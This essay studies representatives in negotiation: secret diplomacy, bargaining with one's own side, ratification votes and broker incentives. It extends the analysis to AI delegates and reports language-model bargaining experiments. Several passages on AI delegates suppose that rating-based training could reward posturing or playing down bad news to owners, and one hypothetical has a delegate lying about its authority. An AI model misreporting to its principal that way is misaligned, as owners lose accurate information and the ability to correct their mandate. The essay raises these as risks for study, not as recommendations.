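Secret diplomacy fits the premises about posturing fairly well. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Kennedy administration privately assured the Soviet Union that American missiles would leave Turkey, provided that Moscow kept the assurance secret. The administration worried about how a public trade would look at home and to its allies. But this secrecy went further than closed-door bargaining as economists usually define it, where principals can't see the talks but do see the final outcome. American voters didn't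 see the whole outcome, so they couldn't judge whether the concession was worth making.

Secrecy of this kind gives a disloyal leader an opportunity. Malis and Smith (2021) model a leader who makes a concession to a foreign power in exchange for a diplomatic visit. A challenger at home sees the visit but may never learn the size of the concession. Hidden bargaining makes such exchanges possible, and in the model they always benefit the foreign power. One remedy is to negotiate in private but publish the whole agreement. Constituents could then judge the terms, but they still wouldn't know whether better ones had been available.

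A representative whose loyalty nobody doubts may still posture to look competent. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At* models principals who are unsure how well their agents can assess the other side's preferences. In the model, low-skill agents bargain more aggressively when principals can see the whole process than when they see only the outcome. A skilled broker might hold out because they have noticed that a buyer is desperate, so a broker who has noticed nothing can hold out too and look just as perceptive, unless the buyer leaves.

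Surveillance can also make a representative tougher even when the representative has no concern for reputation. *Open- versus closed-door negotiations* analyses constituents who can refuse the final agreement and can also end the talks after a rejected offer. A counterpart who rejects an offer therefore risks losing any deal, so the representative can demand more. What constituents learn during the talks makes rejection more attractive to the counterpart, but in this model the fear of termination is stronger. The effect comes from the rule that constituents can stop the talks, and watching matters because it lets them use that power.

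### When the principal can read everything

An AI delegate can easily give its principal a complete transcript of every negotiation. Much of the discipline that comes from being watched should remain, because it doesn't depend on embarrassment. An owner who finds that the delegate revealed the $300,000 limit in its second message can change its instructions or switch to another system. A company with thousands of negotiations can't read every transcript, but it can check a sample. And if the principal can stop the talks midway, the counterpart has the same reason to fear rejecting an offer as it would with a human delegate.

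Posturing may persist too, even if the delegate has no face to save. Suppose a developer trains a delegate on ratings from people who read its transcripts, and they prefer firm refusals to friendly questions. The training will push the delegate towards firm refusals, whether or not they lead to better deals. Buyers who choose between products by reading sample transcripts create similar pressure, because products that look tough will sell.

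Judging delegates by results would avoid this, but it takes many of them. In the earlier example, a delegate that accepted $312,000 would serve the seller better on average than one that held out for $318,000 with an even chance of losing the buyer. Anyone who reads only the transcripts of completed sales will see $318,000 against $312,000 and choose the wrong delegate. Counting the lost sales as well corrects this, but after one attempt each, the tougher delegate will still look better half the time. After ten attempts each, it will be ahead about one time in six, and after a hundred, almost never. A large company can therefore choose a delegate by its record, but a family selling one house has to rely on transcripts or someone else's figures.

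No experiment published through 2026 seems to have tested whether language models bargain differently when they are told that their principal is watching. The closest study, by Pan and colleagues, doesn't isolate the effect of being watched, because its simulated user took part in the work and could react and give directions.

A better test could use Druckman and Rozelle's design. An experimenter could tell every copy of a delegate that the owner will judge the final price, but tell only half of them that the owner is also reading the conversation. If the copies that were told about the reading made more threats or kept quiet about the school year, they might be imitating people who have an audience, or they might have learned from rated transcripts that toughness pleases readers. Repeating the test on a version of the model trained on human text but not yet on human ratings could help separate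 these explanations.

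## The second negotiation, with one's own side

A representative may know exactly what the principal wants and still find nobody who will agree to it. If the owner of the house insisted on $340,000 and no buyer would pay more than $330,000, the broker would have to bargain with the owner before the house could sell. Walton and McKersie included this second negotiation in their 1965 theory of labour talks and called it *intraorganizational bargaining*. *Negotiating Transformation* (Cutcher-Gershenfeld, McKersie and Walton, 1989) describes its function as achieving consensus within each side.

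The idea of internal bargaining came from watching real disputes. Mayor's *Remembering Robert McKersie, who reshaped how we understand negotiation* reports that the earliest drafts of the 1965 book had nothing on it. McKersie credited the addition to the Chicago civil rights movement, whose factions had to settle their own differences while negotiating with employers. The United Auto Workers barred McKersie from its strategy sessions when it bargained with the manufacturer International Harvester, so he persuaded a union representative to describe each session afterwards.

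Organisations have to bargain internally because their members rarely all want the same thing. Walton and McKersie, quoted in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015), observe that people on the same side may disagree about priorities, the least they would accept, and the relationship they want with the other side. In *Negotiations Behind Negotiations*, Zazzali (2006) argues that internal bargaining is harder for unions than for management, because a chief executive can ultimately dictate management's position while union leaders have to build a consensus and win votes.

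Managers have trouble with their own side too. At the Budd Company's metal-stamping plant in Detroit, managers wanted more flexible rules for changing the dies on the presses, but neither their bargaining team nor the union could draft a clause that the company's own industrial relations staff thought workable. According to Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues, the production manager and the union leaders eventually bypassed that staff and agreed on a broad statement of intent.

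Negotiators are sometimes less willing to settle than the people they represent. In December 1996 the 105 musicians of the San Francisco Symphony began a strike that lasted 67 days. Mnookin, Friedman and Cutcher-Gershenfeld (2012) report in *A New Direction* that the musicians overrode most of their negotiating committee, who wanted to hold out longer. The *Recording VP Report* (2025) of Local 802 AFM, the New York musicians' union, describes an "innate tension" between any union and its bargaining committees, whose goals and strategy may differ from the union's.

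### How negotiators close the gap

Walton and McKersie argue that a negotiator has to bring the constituents' expectations into line with what the other side will give, and can do so by persuasion, delay or hiding concessions. For example, Schelling's union officials might stir up their members to expect $2 and then find that management refuses to go above $1.60.

The officials could persuade the members by showing them what similar firms pay, or by bringing a few of the angriest to the next session to hear the refusal themselves. They could also delay, because an offer that looks insulting in March may look acceptable in June, when savings have run down and workers at the plant across town have settled for $1.55. Or they could bundle the $1.60 with pension payments and a new job grade, announce "a $2 package", and hope nobody works out that the extras are worth only 15 cents. Persuasion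 and delay leave the members better informed, although delay means weeks without a contract. Hiding the concession gives them a false belief that they will take into the next round of talks.

Hiding concessions is easier with the counterpart's help. Friedman, who studied the rituals of labour negotiation, describes negotiators as actors who perform loyalty and skill for their teammates and constituents, while the lead bargainers talk privately backstage. *Bargaining over How* similarly argues that the habit of sending all dialogue through a chief negotiator hinders joint problem-solving but can help leaders manage splits within their own team.

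Dropping the performance can go badly. When a new management team at International Harvester tried a more open style, the union interpreted it in the traditional way. Groups within both sides came to expect different things from the talks, which broke down and led to a crippling strike.

One experiment suggests that negotiators don't always lower their own side's expectations. In *Intraorganizational bargaining*, Turner simulated talks between teachers and a school board, recorded what negotiators told their teams in private, and varied how much negotiators and their teams trusted each other and shared goals. Negotiators with high trust, and those whose goals matched their team's, more often urged the team to aim higher. Perhaps negotiators find it more pleasant to raise expectations than to lower them, so they put off lowering them until the other side has refused.

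### Suspicion and monitoring

A negotiator who tries to change the constituents' minds can look like a messenger for the other side. Druckman, in *Boundary Roles*, credits Walton and McKersie with the concept of a *boundary role*, a position in which the negotiator faces conflicting expectations from the opponent and their own party. The negotiator has to watch the opponent for signs of movement and the constituents for signs of what they want. *Boundary role conflict* models the task of dealing with constituents as building a package that scores well on both the negotiator's priorities and theirs. In experiments, this model explained a significant part of the variation in people's decisions.

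The psychologist J. Stacy Adams argued in 1976 that a representative's position can start a vicious circle. Representatives spend time away from their organisation and have to understand what outsiders want, so their colleagues begin to doubt their loyalty and monitor them more closely. The representatives then avoid any concession that might look disloyal. This rigidity leads to worse results, which make their colleagues more suspicious.

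The evidence is better for the later links than for the earlier ones. The few direct experiments on surveillance give some support to the idea that monitoring makes representatives more rigid. The experiments with hawkish and dovish constituencies suggest that rigidity often worsens results, though not when the counterpart represents doves.

It is less clear that contact with outsiders causes suspicion, or that suspicion causes monitoring. *Multiple Meanings of Trust in Negotiation Theory and Research* concludes that trust between negotiators and constituents usually means shared loyalty. That fits Adams's idea of what constituents worry about, but it doesn't show that contact makes them worry. *Trust, Monitoring, and Cooperative Behavior in Mixed-Motive Intergroup Negotiations* (2000) notes that trust and monitoring had attracted much theory but far less testing.

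Wall (1977), in *Intergroup Bargaining*, studied how the other side's constituent also influences representatives. Each participant bargained for one constituent against an opposing representative, and the experimenter played everybody else. Participants bargained differently depending on the stance the opposing constituent announced. The size or direction of this effect depended on how the opposing representative behaved and on whether participants generally felt in control of what happened to them. Representatives therefore seem to pay attention to the other side's internal politics as well as their own. But the experiment couldn't test the start of Adams's circle, because a constituent played by the experimenter can't become genuinely suspicious.

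Trust seems to give negotiators more freedom. In Turner's simulation, negotiators who were highly trusted defended their own proposals more often in front of their team, and at the table they spoke more for themselves and less for their party. This is roughly what Adams's model predicts for a representative whom nobody suspects.

Self-esteem can also affect how negotiators respond to being accountable to their constituents. *A reformulation of the intraorganizational bargaining process*, a Purdue University dissertation, reports a simulated labour-management negotiation that varied this accountability. High accountability pushed negotiators with low self-esteem towards their constituents' wishes, while those with high self-esteem responded about equally to high and low accountability. Training in how to bargain with one's own side reduced the pressure at both levels. The experiment examined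 the preferences negotiators formed before bargaining, so it can't show whether self-esteem led to better deals.

The self-esteem result suggests a stake effect, since a need for approval would explain why the same pressure affected some people and not others. A belief effect is also possible, because people with low self-esteem may think their constituents know better.

*Negotiating as a Group Representative*, a review of the research, reports that the disproportionate influence of hawks on representatives is weaker when the hawks have low status in the group, and when experimenters prime representatives to care about other people's outcomes. Representatives who follow high-status hawks may want their approval, or may be guessing, perhaps correctly, that the hawks' view will prevail.

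### What constituents reward

Constituents may care more about whether the representative did what they expected than about results, which Adams's circle assumes they care about. *Biased judgment and decision making in constituents evaluating representatives in negotiation* reports three studies of how people choose and judge representatives. The first used an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes how to split a sum and neither side gets anything if the other rejects the proposal. Constituents preferred representatives whose offers matched their expectations. They also rated these representatives more highly and were more likely to rehire them, regardless of how the negotiation turned out.

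The second study found that the direction of the mismatch made no difference. Suppose a constituent expects to offer the other side $40 out of $100. A representative who offers $30 and has it accepted earns the constituent an extra $10, but departs from expectations as much as one who offers $50. In the third study, constituents did not learn to overcome the bias over time. The proposed explanation is *naive realism*, people's belief that they see the world as it is, so anyone who sees it differently must be misinformed or biased.

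If this holds outside the laboratory, constituents may keep their confidence in a rigid representative who follows their plan and fails, but lose it in a flexible one who succeeds. The ultimatum game may exaggerate the problem, though, because it is so simple that a representative has little expertise to offer. A homeowner might defer more readily to a broker who has sold forty other houses on the same street.

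*Concession Bargaining and Unions*, by Craft, Abboushi and Labovitz, suggests that when employers demanded pay cuts or looser work rules, the negotiations damaged union leaders' credibility and the unions' solidarity. The members weren't necessarily unfair to their leaders, some of whom may have conceded more than they had to.

### When the mandate is wrong

Negotiators sometimes learn during the talks that the people they represent have asked for too much. Suppose, for example, that the workers at a factory think there is a 70% chance that the company can afford a rise of $2.20 an hour and a 30% chance that it can afford only $1.70. They expect a strike to win whatever the company can afford, but to cost them the equivalent of 20 cents an hour. Striking is therefore worth $2.00 an hour in the first case and $1.50 in the second, or $1.85 on average, so they tell their negotiator to accept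 nothing below $1.85.

The company then opens its books to the negotiator, who becomes convinced that it can't go above $1.70. It offers $1.65. The negotiator's mandate is to refuse, but the $1.85 figure depended on a guess about the company's finances. Given the company's actual finances, a strike is worth only $1.50, so that is the workers' real reservation value. The bargaining zone runs from $1.50 to $1.70, but the workers don't know it exists.

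*Negotiation as a Learning Process* describes bargaining as a process in which each side chooses a strategy based on what it expects of the other, and changes the strategy when the expectation proves wrong. Using a representative complicates this, because the representative learns of the mistake while working under a mandate that someone else set.

The negotiator could obey and lead the workers into a strike that leaves them 15 cents worse off than if they had accepted the offer. The negotiator could also avoid the strike by presenting the $1.65 as better than it is, but that would deny the workers the choice. The remaining option is to go back to the workers, explain what the books show and ask for a new mandate.

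The workers then have to decide whether to believe the negotiator's report that the company is poor, since a disloyal negotiator would say the same thing. Suppose a loyal negotiator reports that the company is poor only when this is true, and a disloyal one reports it regardless. If the workers are 90% sure of the negotiator's loyalty, the report raises their estimate that the company is poor from 30% to 81%, which is 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10). A strike now looks worth about $1.59, so they accept $1.65. If they are only 70% sure, the estimate rises to 59%, a strike looks worth about $1.71, and they walk out. Distrust can therefore ruin a deal even when the negotiator is truthful, flexible and unmonitored.

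Evidence that doesn't depend on the negotiator's loyalty would help. The workers could send their own accountant to see the books, or investigate the problem themselves. When Xerox announced that it would subcontract about 150 jobs, the company and the union set up a team of hourly workers to look for savings. Cutcher-Gershenfeld and colleagues report that within six months the team found more than the $3 million needed to keep the work in house. The savings required changes to work rules and management practices, which the two sides then agreed to in collective bargaining. Workers would probably have been more suspicious of the same proposals from a union official who had just come out of a private meeting.

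### What an AI delegate has to report

Some of these problems arise only when the negotiator is a person with divided loyalties. A program doesn't form friendships with the other side, and there is no obvious reason to expect anything like the self-esteem result. But a principal may doubt an AI delegate's report for other reasons, such as the possibility that the counterpart fooled it. In the factory example, a delegate that believes 30% of false claims of poverty is no more useful to the workers than a negotiator they think is 70% likely to be loyal, because they would strike in either case.

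Like a human negotiator, an AI delegate learns things at the table that its principal doesn't know, and a full transcript doesn't change this until somebody reads it. The delegate therefore has to report bad news, with evidence, and ask for a revised mandate.

Fixing every permitted concession in advance is unlikely to remove the need to negotiate with one's own side. *Why Big Companies Struggle to Negotiate Great Deals* describes a consulting firm that gave its negotiators a list of preapproved concessions so they could close deals without asking. The conditions became so long and restrictive that they almost never fitted a live negotiation, and one lead negotiator said winning a deal within them "never happens". Formal approval of the finished deal doesn't help either if the delegate has already rejected a good offer.

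The way people judge representatives could make delegates less likely to report honestly. If owners prefer delegates that make the offers they expected, training on owners' ratings could reward sticking to a bad mandate or playing down the evidence against it, just as it could reward posturing. The result would resemble a union official's hidden concession, except that fear of losing a job would not be the cause.

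Owners can make bad news easier to recognise by giving the reason for a mandate along with the figure. Suppose an owner says, "Ask for $340,000, because the house next door sold for that." If a buyer points out that the house next door has an extra bedroom, the delegate can report that the reason no longer holds and ask whether the price should change.

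## When the principal must approve the deal

*Ratification* is the principal's approval of a deal reached by a representative, and the deal is not binding without it. For example, union members may have to approve a contract their officials negotiated with management, and the Senate can reject a treaty the president has signed. Ratification gives the principal a veto, and because the counterpart usually knows about the veto, it can change the talks long before anyone votes.

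In *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described such negotiations as a *two-level game*. At Level I, the negotiators bargain with each other and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's own side decides whether to ratify it. The *win-set* is the set of all Level I agreements that would get enough support at home. Both sides must ratify the same text, and any amendment reopens the talks, so constituents have to take or leave the agreement as it stands. They therefore compare it with no agreement, not with a better version they can imagine.

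Putnam counts as ratification any decision at home that a deal needs to take effect, whether or not it involves a vote. If a government agrees to an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund and the country's unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed.

A deal has to lie inside both win-sets, so anything that shrinks one of them makes a deal less likely. A win-set is smaller when constituents can manage comfortably without a deal, as when a striker's spouse also earns a wage. It is also smaller when the rules require two-thirds of the votes instead of a simple majority. Disagreement among constituents can make the win-set larger. Suppose 45% of constituents would accept plan A but not plan B, 45% would accept B but not A, and 10% would accept either. Under majority rule, both plans would pass with 55%. If 90% would accept only A, B would fail. A negotiator with binding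 instructions to get A might therefore miss a deal on B that a divided constituency would have approved.

### Schelling's conjecture

A small win-set also has an advantage, because negotiators whose constituents would reject most deals have a good reason to refuse a demand that the counterpart can't argue away. Political scientists call this the Schelling conjecture, after Schelling's argument about the agent whose board can't meet. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state reminded the Panamanians several times that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty.

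Suppose a union's negotiators would accept a rise as low as 40 cents an hour, and the company would pay up to 70. If the two sides split the difference, they settle at 55. Now suppose the members have to ratify the contract and will vote down anything below 55. Possible deals now run from 55 to 70, and splitting the difference gives 62.5. The members have gained 7.5 cents because their negotiators have less freedom. But if the members insist on 75, no deal is possible, and they lose the rise.

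The gain isn't guaranteed even when a deal is possible. The company could reply that the talks were heading for 55 anyway and that 55 would pass. Humphreys notes in *Strategic Ratification* that in most formal models, ratifiers matter only if they prefer no deal to the one the negotiators would have reached without them. By that logic, a threshold of 55 changes nothing, but a threshold of 60 raises the settlement to at least 60.

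Humphreys argues that these models underestimate ratifiers by assuming that they consider only the current offer. Real ratifiers may reject an acceptable deal because they expect the talks to reopen and produce a better one. In Humphreys's own model, ratifiers who think ahead like this help their negotiator even when they would prefer any deal to none. The exceptions are extreme cases in which the negotiators are very impatient and the gains are hard to divide.

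A group can deliberately shrink its win-set by changing its voting rule. Suppose 60 of a union's 100 members would accept 50 cents, and the other 40 want at least 60 cents. Under majority rule, a 50-cent deal passes. Under a two-thirds rule, the company needs votes from some of the 40, so it must offer 60 cents. Haller and Holden show in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power* (1997) that a supermajority rule can win the group a larger share, but that a minority may then block a deal that would have benefited the group. In the example, this happens if the company can't afford more than 58 cents. Sethi and Yoo also find in *Group bargaining* (2024) that a group's share rises with the majority it requires, and that the group's size makes no difference.

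The counterpart may need approval too. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) models this case and finds that a tightly constrained negotiator who faces a loosely or moderately constrained one gets a better deal than if neither were constrained, while the other gets a worse one. A hawkish principal helps a more conciliatory negotiator only up to a point. Koenig and Slapin (2004) describe work by Milner and Rosendorff on governments that need their legislature's approval. A hawkish legislature can help such a government get what it wants, but if the two are too far apart, the deal mostly reflects what the legislature wants.

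### When the counterpart has to guess

Now suppose the company no longer knows exactly what the members will accept. Their threshold is either 55 or 65, with equal probability, and the company can make one final offer. An offer of 65 is sure to pass and is 5 cents below the most the company would pay. An offer of 55 saves 15 cents but passes only half the time, so it saves 7.5 cents on average. The company therefore offers 55, and half the deals fail even though it would have paid 65. It would offer 65 only if it thought the chance of the higher threshold was greater than two in three.

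Whether these deals fail during bargaining or in the vote depends on what the union's own negotiators know. If they know that the members want 65, they won't sign for 55. If they are guessing too, they may sign a contract that the members reject. *When and How Do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (Iida, 1993), which turned Putnam's argument into a formal model, is consistent with this. In the model, when only the other side is uncertain about the constraint, it may or may not add bargaining power, but it doesn't make ratification difficult. If the negotiator's own side is uncertain, ratification can fail, although a constrained negotiator may still do better on average than an unconstrained one.

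Tarar finds that with incomplete information, the opposite of Schelling's conjecture can occur, and the two sides may take so long to agree that both end up worse off than if neither had needed approval.

Negotiators often misjudge the politics on the other side. At an economic summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy as part of a package with the United States and Japan. Putnam reports that Chancellor Schmidt acted reluctant to the end but privately wanted the stimulus, which he could hardly have got past his domestic opponents without foreign pressure. Most of the American officials didn't understand his domestic strategy.

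Putnam calls it *involuntary defection* when negotiators can't keep a promise because ratification fails. For example, American negotiators in the Kennedy Round of trade talks agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to abolish it. *Voluntary defection* is breaking a promise that one could have kept, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The difference matters because the prospect of future dealings gives people a reason not to cheat, but it doesn't give a negotiator the votes needed for ratification. Counterparts can't always tell which kind of defection has happened, and a negotiator who has changed their mind can blame the voters.

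The risk of a failed vote also makes a signed agreement less valuable to the counterpart, who may ask for more in return. Negotiators therefore want the counterpart to believe that the proposed deal is certain to pass, but that one slightly better for the counterpart would fail. Before the Bonn summit, President Carter sent a senator to persuade Schmidt that freeing American oil prices immediately was politically impossible, but freeing them by 1981 was feasible.

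A second round of talks may not solve the problem of guessing what the members will accept. If the company can offer 65 after the members reject 55, those who would have settled for 55 also have a reason to vote no. Once enough of them do, the company can no longer learn much about their real threshold from a rejection, and it may refuse to raise its offer. Iida (1996) found that both renegotiation and polling constituents before the talks can lead them to vote strategically, which tightens the negotiator's constraint.

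### Treaties and union votes

Case studies of diplomacy give the conjecture mixed support. *Double-Edged Diplomacy*, a 1993 book that Putnam edited with Peter Evans and Harold Jacobson, applied the two-level framework to cases that included the World Economic Conference of 1933 and East-West bargaining over Germany. According to Hug and Koenig (2002), these studies found hardly any general support for the simple version of the conjecture. That may be because a ratifier has no consistent effect. Humphreys cites a 1999 analysis by Hammond and Prins in which a ratifier could help or hurt either negotiator, or both, depending on what everyone wanted.

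Meunier and co-authors support Schelling more, arguing that the European Union has often succeeded in trade talks with the United States because its institutions give its negotiators unusual bargaining power. This is plausible, but the two sides differ in many other ways, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from the approval rules.

The data on unions are better. When Congress created the Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service in 1947, many people thought union members were more moderate than their leaders. Congress therefore directed the service to encourage secret ballots on employers' final offers when talks were stuck. Twenty years later, the service's director, Simkin (1967), reported the opposite problem in *Refusals to Ratify Contracts*. In the two years to June 1967, union members had voted down tentative agreements in 1,937 of the cases in which the service's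 mediators took part.

The share of these cases with at least one rejection rose from 8.7% in the 1964 fiscal year to 14.2% in 1967. These were the difficult cases, in which a mediator sat at the bargaining table, so the rejection rate for all contract talks must have been much lower. Simkin also thought the number of rejections might be up to 5% too high, because it was hard to separate real agreements from company offers that a union committee had passed along without supporting.

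Mediators recorded what happened after the rejection in 1,543 cases. Members later accepted the same deal in 14%, a rearranged deal that cost no more in 19%, and an improvement of less than a cent an hour per year in another 14%. In the remaining 53%, they gained a cent or more. Most rejections didn't involve a strike, so workers often lost little to get these gains. When there was a strike, it was less clear that they came out ahead. In 43% of the strike cases, workers gained little or nothing after an average of 19 extra days on strike. Some who gained a cent or more must also have lost money overall, since a worker on $3 an hour who misses 15 working days loses $360, and an extra cent an hour brings in only about $20 a year.

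Over half of the rejections led to a better offer, but these figures are not clear evidence for Schelling. Simkin observed that managers who feared a rejection sometimes decided to "hold something back", so part of the later improvement in those cases was money that the company would otherwise have offered at the start. To measure the advantage of ratification, we would need to compare final contracts at similar firms with and without a vote, which the mediators' figures don't allow.

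Some constituents do seem to vote strategically. The mediators judged that a quarter of the rejections were tactical, often the work of factions within the union. In a few cases, union leaders and managers even seem to have colluded on an agreement that was bound to fail, so that serious bargaining could begin after the rejection.

Members still reject agreements, though there don't seem to be comparable recent figures on how often. Axios' *Second rail union rejects Biden-brokered labor deal* (2022) reports that about 61% of voting railway signalmen turned down a national agreement. Their president said it was the first time he could remember this happening. In 2024, Boeing machinists rejected a deal that would have raised their wages by 35% over four years, with 64% of votes against it (Bloomberg Law, *Boeing CEO's Effort to Rebuild Planemaker Suffers Strike Setback*, 2024). The head of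 their union district then said he wanted to hear what Boeing would offer instead (Bloomberg Government, *Boeing Workers' Deal Rejection Banks on Longshot Pension Return*).

Giving members the final say doesn't necessarily make them choose moderate negotiators. *Union Leaders as Experts* (Olofsgård 2010) models unions that must let their members vote on both leaders and wage offers. Members still have reason to elect militant leaders if the leaders have information that members need when they vote. Conflict can occur in the model even though there is always a deal that suits both sides.

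There seem to be few laboratory experiments in which human negotiators reach a deal and a separate group of people votes on it. The nearest human evidence comes from three-person bargaining games, where requiring unanimity can delay agreement.

### Vetoes between language models

Ratification affects bargaining through the rules of the negotiation, so its effects should carry over to AI delegates. If a company's purchasing system can't place an order until a manager confirms it, a supplier gains nothing from an offer the manager will refuse, whether a person or a program did the negotiating. The delegate should get better terms from suppliers who believe the manager must approve the order, but should also lose some deals because of wrong guesses about what the manager will accept.

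Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested part of this. Copies of a language model played three representatives, each told to get the most for its own group. One could request a plan, another made the only offer, and then all three voted. GPT-4.1 played two versions of each of 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted, under both majority rule and unanimity. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left at least one group worse off. Under unanimity, only two passed, and both benefited every group. Giving each representative a veto protected the groups but led to many more failed negotiations.

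A second experiment with another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, shows how the failures came about. In one game, a failed vote would leave the first group with 41 points and the other two with 42 each. The second representative requested a plan worth 51 to the first group, 58 to its own and 60 to the third. The first representative, which controlled the offer, instead proposed 77 for its own group, 33 for the second and 71 for the third. The second representative voted no because its group would get more from a failed vote. The first representative could have offered a plan that paid 57, 47 and 50, so its mistake left its own group 16 points worse off.

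This was typical. The payoffs were public and the proposer was reminded that it needed three yes votes, but it offered a plan that helped everyone in only 6 of 60 games. Choosing at random would have done so in about 30. When the proposer could also see how many groups would gain from each plan, it offered one that helped everyone in 31 games. Across both conditions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the threatened representative vetoed all 83 that would have hurt its group.

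Schelling's conjecture assumes a counterpart who works out what the other side will ratify and adjusts the offer. If the counterpart doesn't do this, the veto leads to failed deals instead of better ones. More capable models may plan ahead better than the ones Ali tested. In the meantime, a delegate could point out which offers its principal would reject, without revealing the lowest offer the principal would accept.

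### When approval takes one tap

The need for human ratification is convincing partly because ratification is slow. A supplier can't ask Congress to reconvene over one clause, but can easily ask an AI delegate to check with an owner who approves deals by tapping a phone. Schelling illustrates the weakness with a buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000 for a house. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and threaten to accept $16,000 otherwise, in which case the third party would win nothing. The bet has then only moved the negotiation to the third party, so it helps the buyer if that person is hard to reach or has little reason to give way.

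Instant approval makes the principal easier to reach, but the principal may still have no reason to give way. If the union members in the example prefer no deal to 54 cents, they will keep refusing however often the company asks, and "My principal will never accept that" is as strong a claim as before. But if the members would take 40 cents, and the company offered more only because it had one chance to get a contract through a slow vote, they lose their advantage when approval is quick. The company can then start at 41 cents and go up a cent at a time until they accept.

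When principals can approve or reject an offer quickly, fewer deals should fail because of a wrong guess. A company that doesn't know whether the members' threshold is 55 or 65 can offer 55, hear that they refuse, and offer 65 a minute later. If the members answer honestly, every deal goes through and the company saves 10 cents on average instead of 7.5. But the members lose almost nothing by refusing, so they have more reason to reject offers they find acceptable, and the company has more reason to hold something back. Quick approval therefore weakens the claim that a principal will refuse, and it probably also makes each refusal less informative.

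A firm could restore its leverage by deliberately making approval slow, for instance with a committee that meets once a month and can't delegate its vote, but this would bring back the risk of failed deals. The supplier would also need proof that the committee can't hold a special meeting, since a delegate could be lying about its authority.

Even when approval is quick, somebody has to judge the deal. A manager with hundreds of agreements to confirm may approve everything, and a supplier who discovers this can ignore the veto. The manager may also refuse whatever they can't evaluate. *The Cherry-Picking Trap* (Ali, Mihm and Siga, 2026) analyses this second problem. In its main example, a proposer privately sees eight possible deals and puts one forward, and the approver has a one-in-four chance of being able to evaluate it. A deal picked at random would benefit both of them 86% of the time,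 but the approver has to consider that the proposer may have picked this one because it favours the proposer.

In equilibrium, the proposer makes an offer that is good for both sides about 84% of the time. But an approver who can't evaluate the offer accepts it only 17% of the time, and about two-thirds of all proposals fail. If the approver always accepted, the proposer would be tempted to choose selfishly too often, so some suspicion is rational. Ali and colleagues see a similar suspicion in the Senate's rejection of the Treaty of Versailles, which Woodrow Wilson had negotiated without consulting the senators.

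The trap depends on the proposer having interests of its own. An AI delegate with no stake in the deal wouldn't select proposals to benefit itself, but the owner may not be sure of that, and the counterpart certainly has a stake in which offers it makes. Helping the approver evaluate proposals can benefit both sides, mainly because more good proposals then pass. Offering several deals at once can also help, although too narrow a menu can make acceptance less likely. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that a proposer who is unsure what the approver wants may do best by letting the approver choose freely, and that the approver often gets their favourite outcome.

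An AI delegate could easily collect alternatives. In the house sale, it might bring back two offers from the same buyer, one of $312,000 with the usual moving date and one of $308,000 with a move after the school year. The owner may know little about the housing market, but they know the later date is worth $6,000 to them, so they can see that the second offer is better. The buyer is also better off with the second offer, because the delay costs them $1,000 but the price is $4,000 lower.

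## How a representative's pay and information affect the deal

If the owner had to pay a broker 6% of the price, both of the owner's offers ($312,000 with the usual moving date and $308,000 with the later one) would leave them worse off than not selling. From $312,000 they would keep about $293,300, which is less than the $300,000 the house is worth to them unsold. To keep $300,000 after commission, they would have to sell for at least $319,150. The bargaining zone with a buyer who will pay up to $330,000 would therefore shrink from $30,000 to about $10,850. A buyer with a limit of $315,000 could buy the house directly from the owner but not through the broker on these terms.

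The zone shrinks because the owner owes the commission only if the house sells. If the broker charged $15,000 in advance, the owner would have spent it either way, and the zone would be $30,000 wide again. The zone also keeps its full width if the owner's limit is a rival offer of $300,000 with the same commission. The owner would keep only $282,000 from the rival, so any price above $300,000 from this buyer would leave the owner with more.

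A broker can save a sale by taking a smaller commission. With the $315,000 buyer, a broker who insists on 6% earns nothing, while one who settles for 4% earns $12,600 and leaves the owner $302,400. Consistent with this, Bazerman and colleagues found in one study that the agent's commission was a smaller percentage of the sale price when the bargaining zone was narrower.

Fees might also explain the experiment's main result, that properties sold for more through agents but more negotiations ended in impasse. If the owner and the buyer split the bargaining zone equally, a 6% commission raises the price from $315,000 to about $324,600, even though nobody bargains harder. The owner then gains only $5,100 over not selling, compared with $15,000 without an agent. This explanation works only if the sellers in the experiment paid the commission. Mediators, who help the two sides agree without representing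 either, had no effect on the price.

### What a broker gains by holding out

Commission also gives brokers different preferences from their clients'. The agent who handles the sale often keeps only part of the 6%, because the seller's and buyer's firms split it and each keeps a cut. Suppose the owner's agent gets 1.5% of the price. An extra $10,000 then brings the owner $9,400 but the agent only $150, and the agent may not think that is worth another weekend of showing people round.

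The agent also has much more to lose from a failed sale than to gain from a better one. Suppose the buyer has offered $320,000 and might go up to $330,000, but might also walk away, leaving the agent with nothing. The agent earns $4,800 at the lower price and $4,950 at the higher, so holding out raises the agent's average earnings only if it works at least 97% of the time. The owner keeps $300,800 or $310,200, and should want the agent to hold out if the chance of success is above 8%. Doubling the agent's percentage doesn't help, because it doubles both of the agent's amounts. The disagreement is milder if the agent expects to find another buyer next month, but the agent still has a reason to tell the owner that $320,000 is an excellent offer.

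Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, tested whether estate agents act on this incentive by comparing houses that agents sold for clients with houses they sold for themselves. Agents who sell their own houses keep the extra money, so they should be more patient. Their houses sold for 3.7% more and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer than clients' houses with similar recorded characteristics. On a $300,000 house, 3.7% is $11,100, of which an agent earning a 1.5% commission would get about $167. Levitt and Syverson argue that agents know more than their clients and can persuade them to sell too cheaply and too quickly.

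But the agents may have owned nicer houses. A house with a new kitchen can look the same in a data set as a shabby one with the same number of rooms. Liu, Nowak and Smith (2018), in *Does the Asset Pricing Premium Reflect Asymmetric or Incomplete Information?*, estimated by the usual method that agents in Phoenix and Atlanta got 3 to 4% more for their own houses, but the premium faded once the estimate also accounted for the wording of the listings. The published version, Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, comes to the same conclusion.

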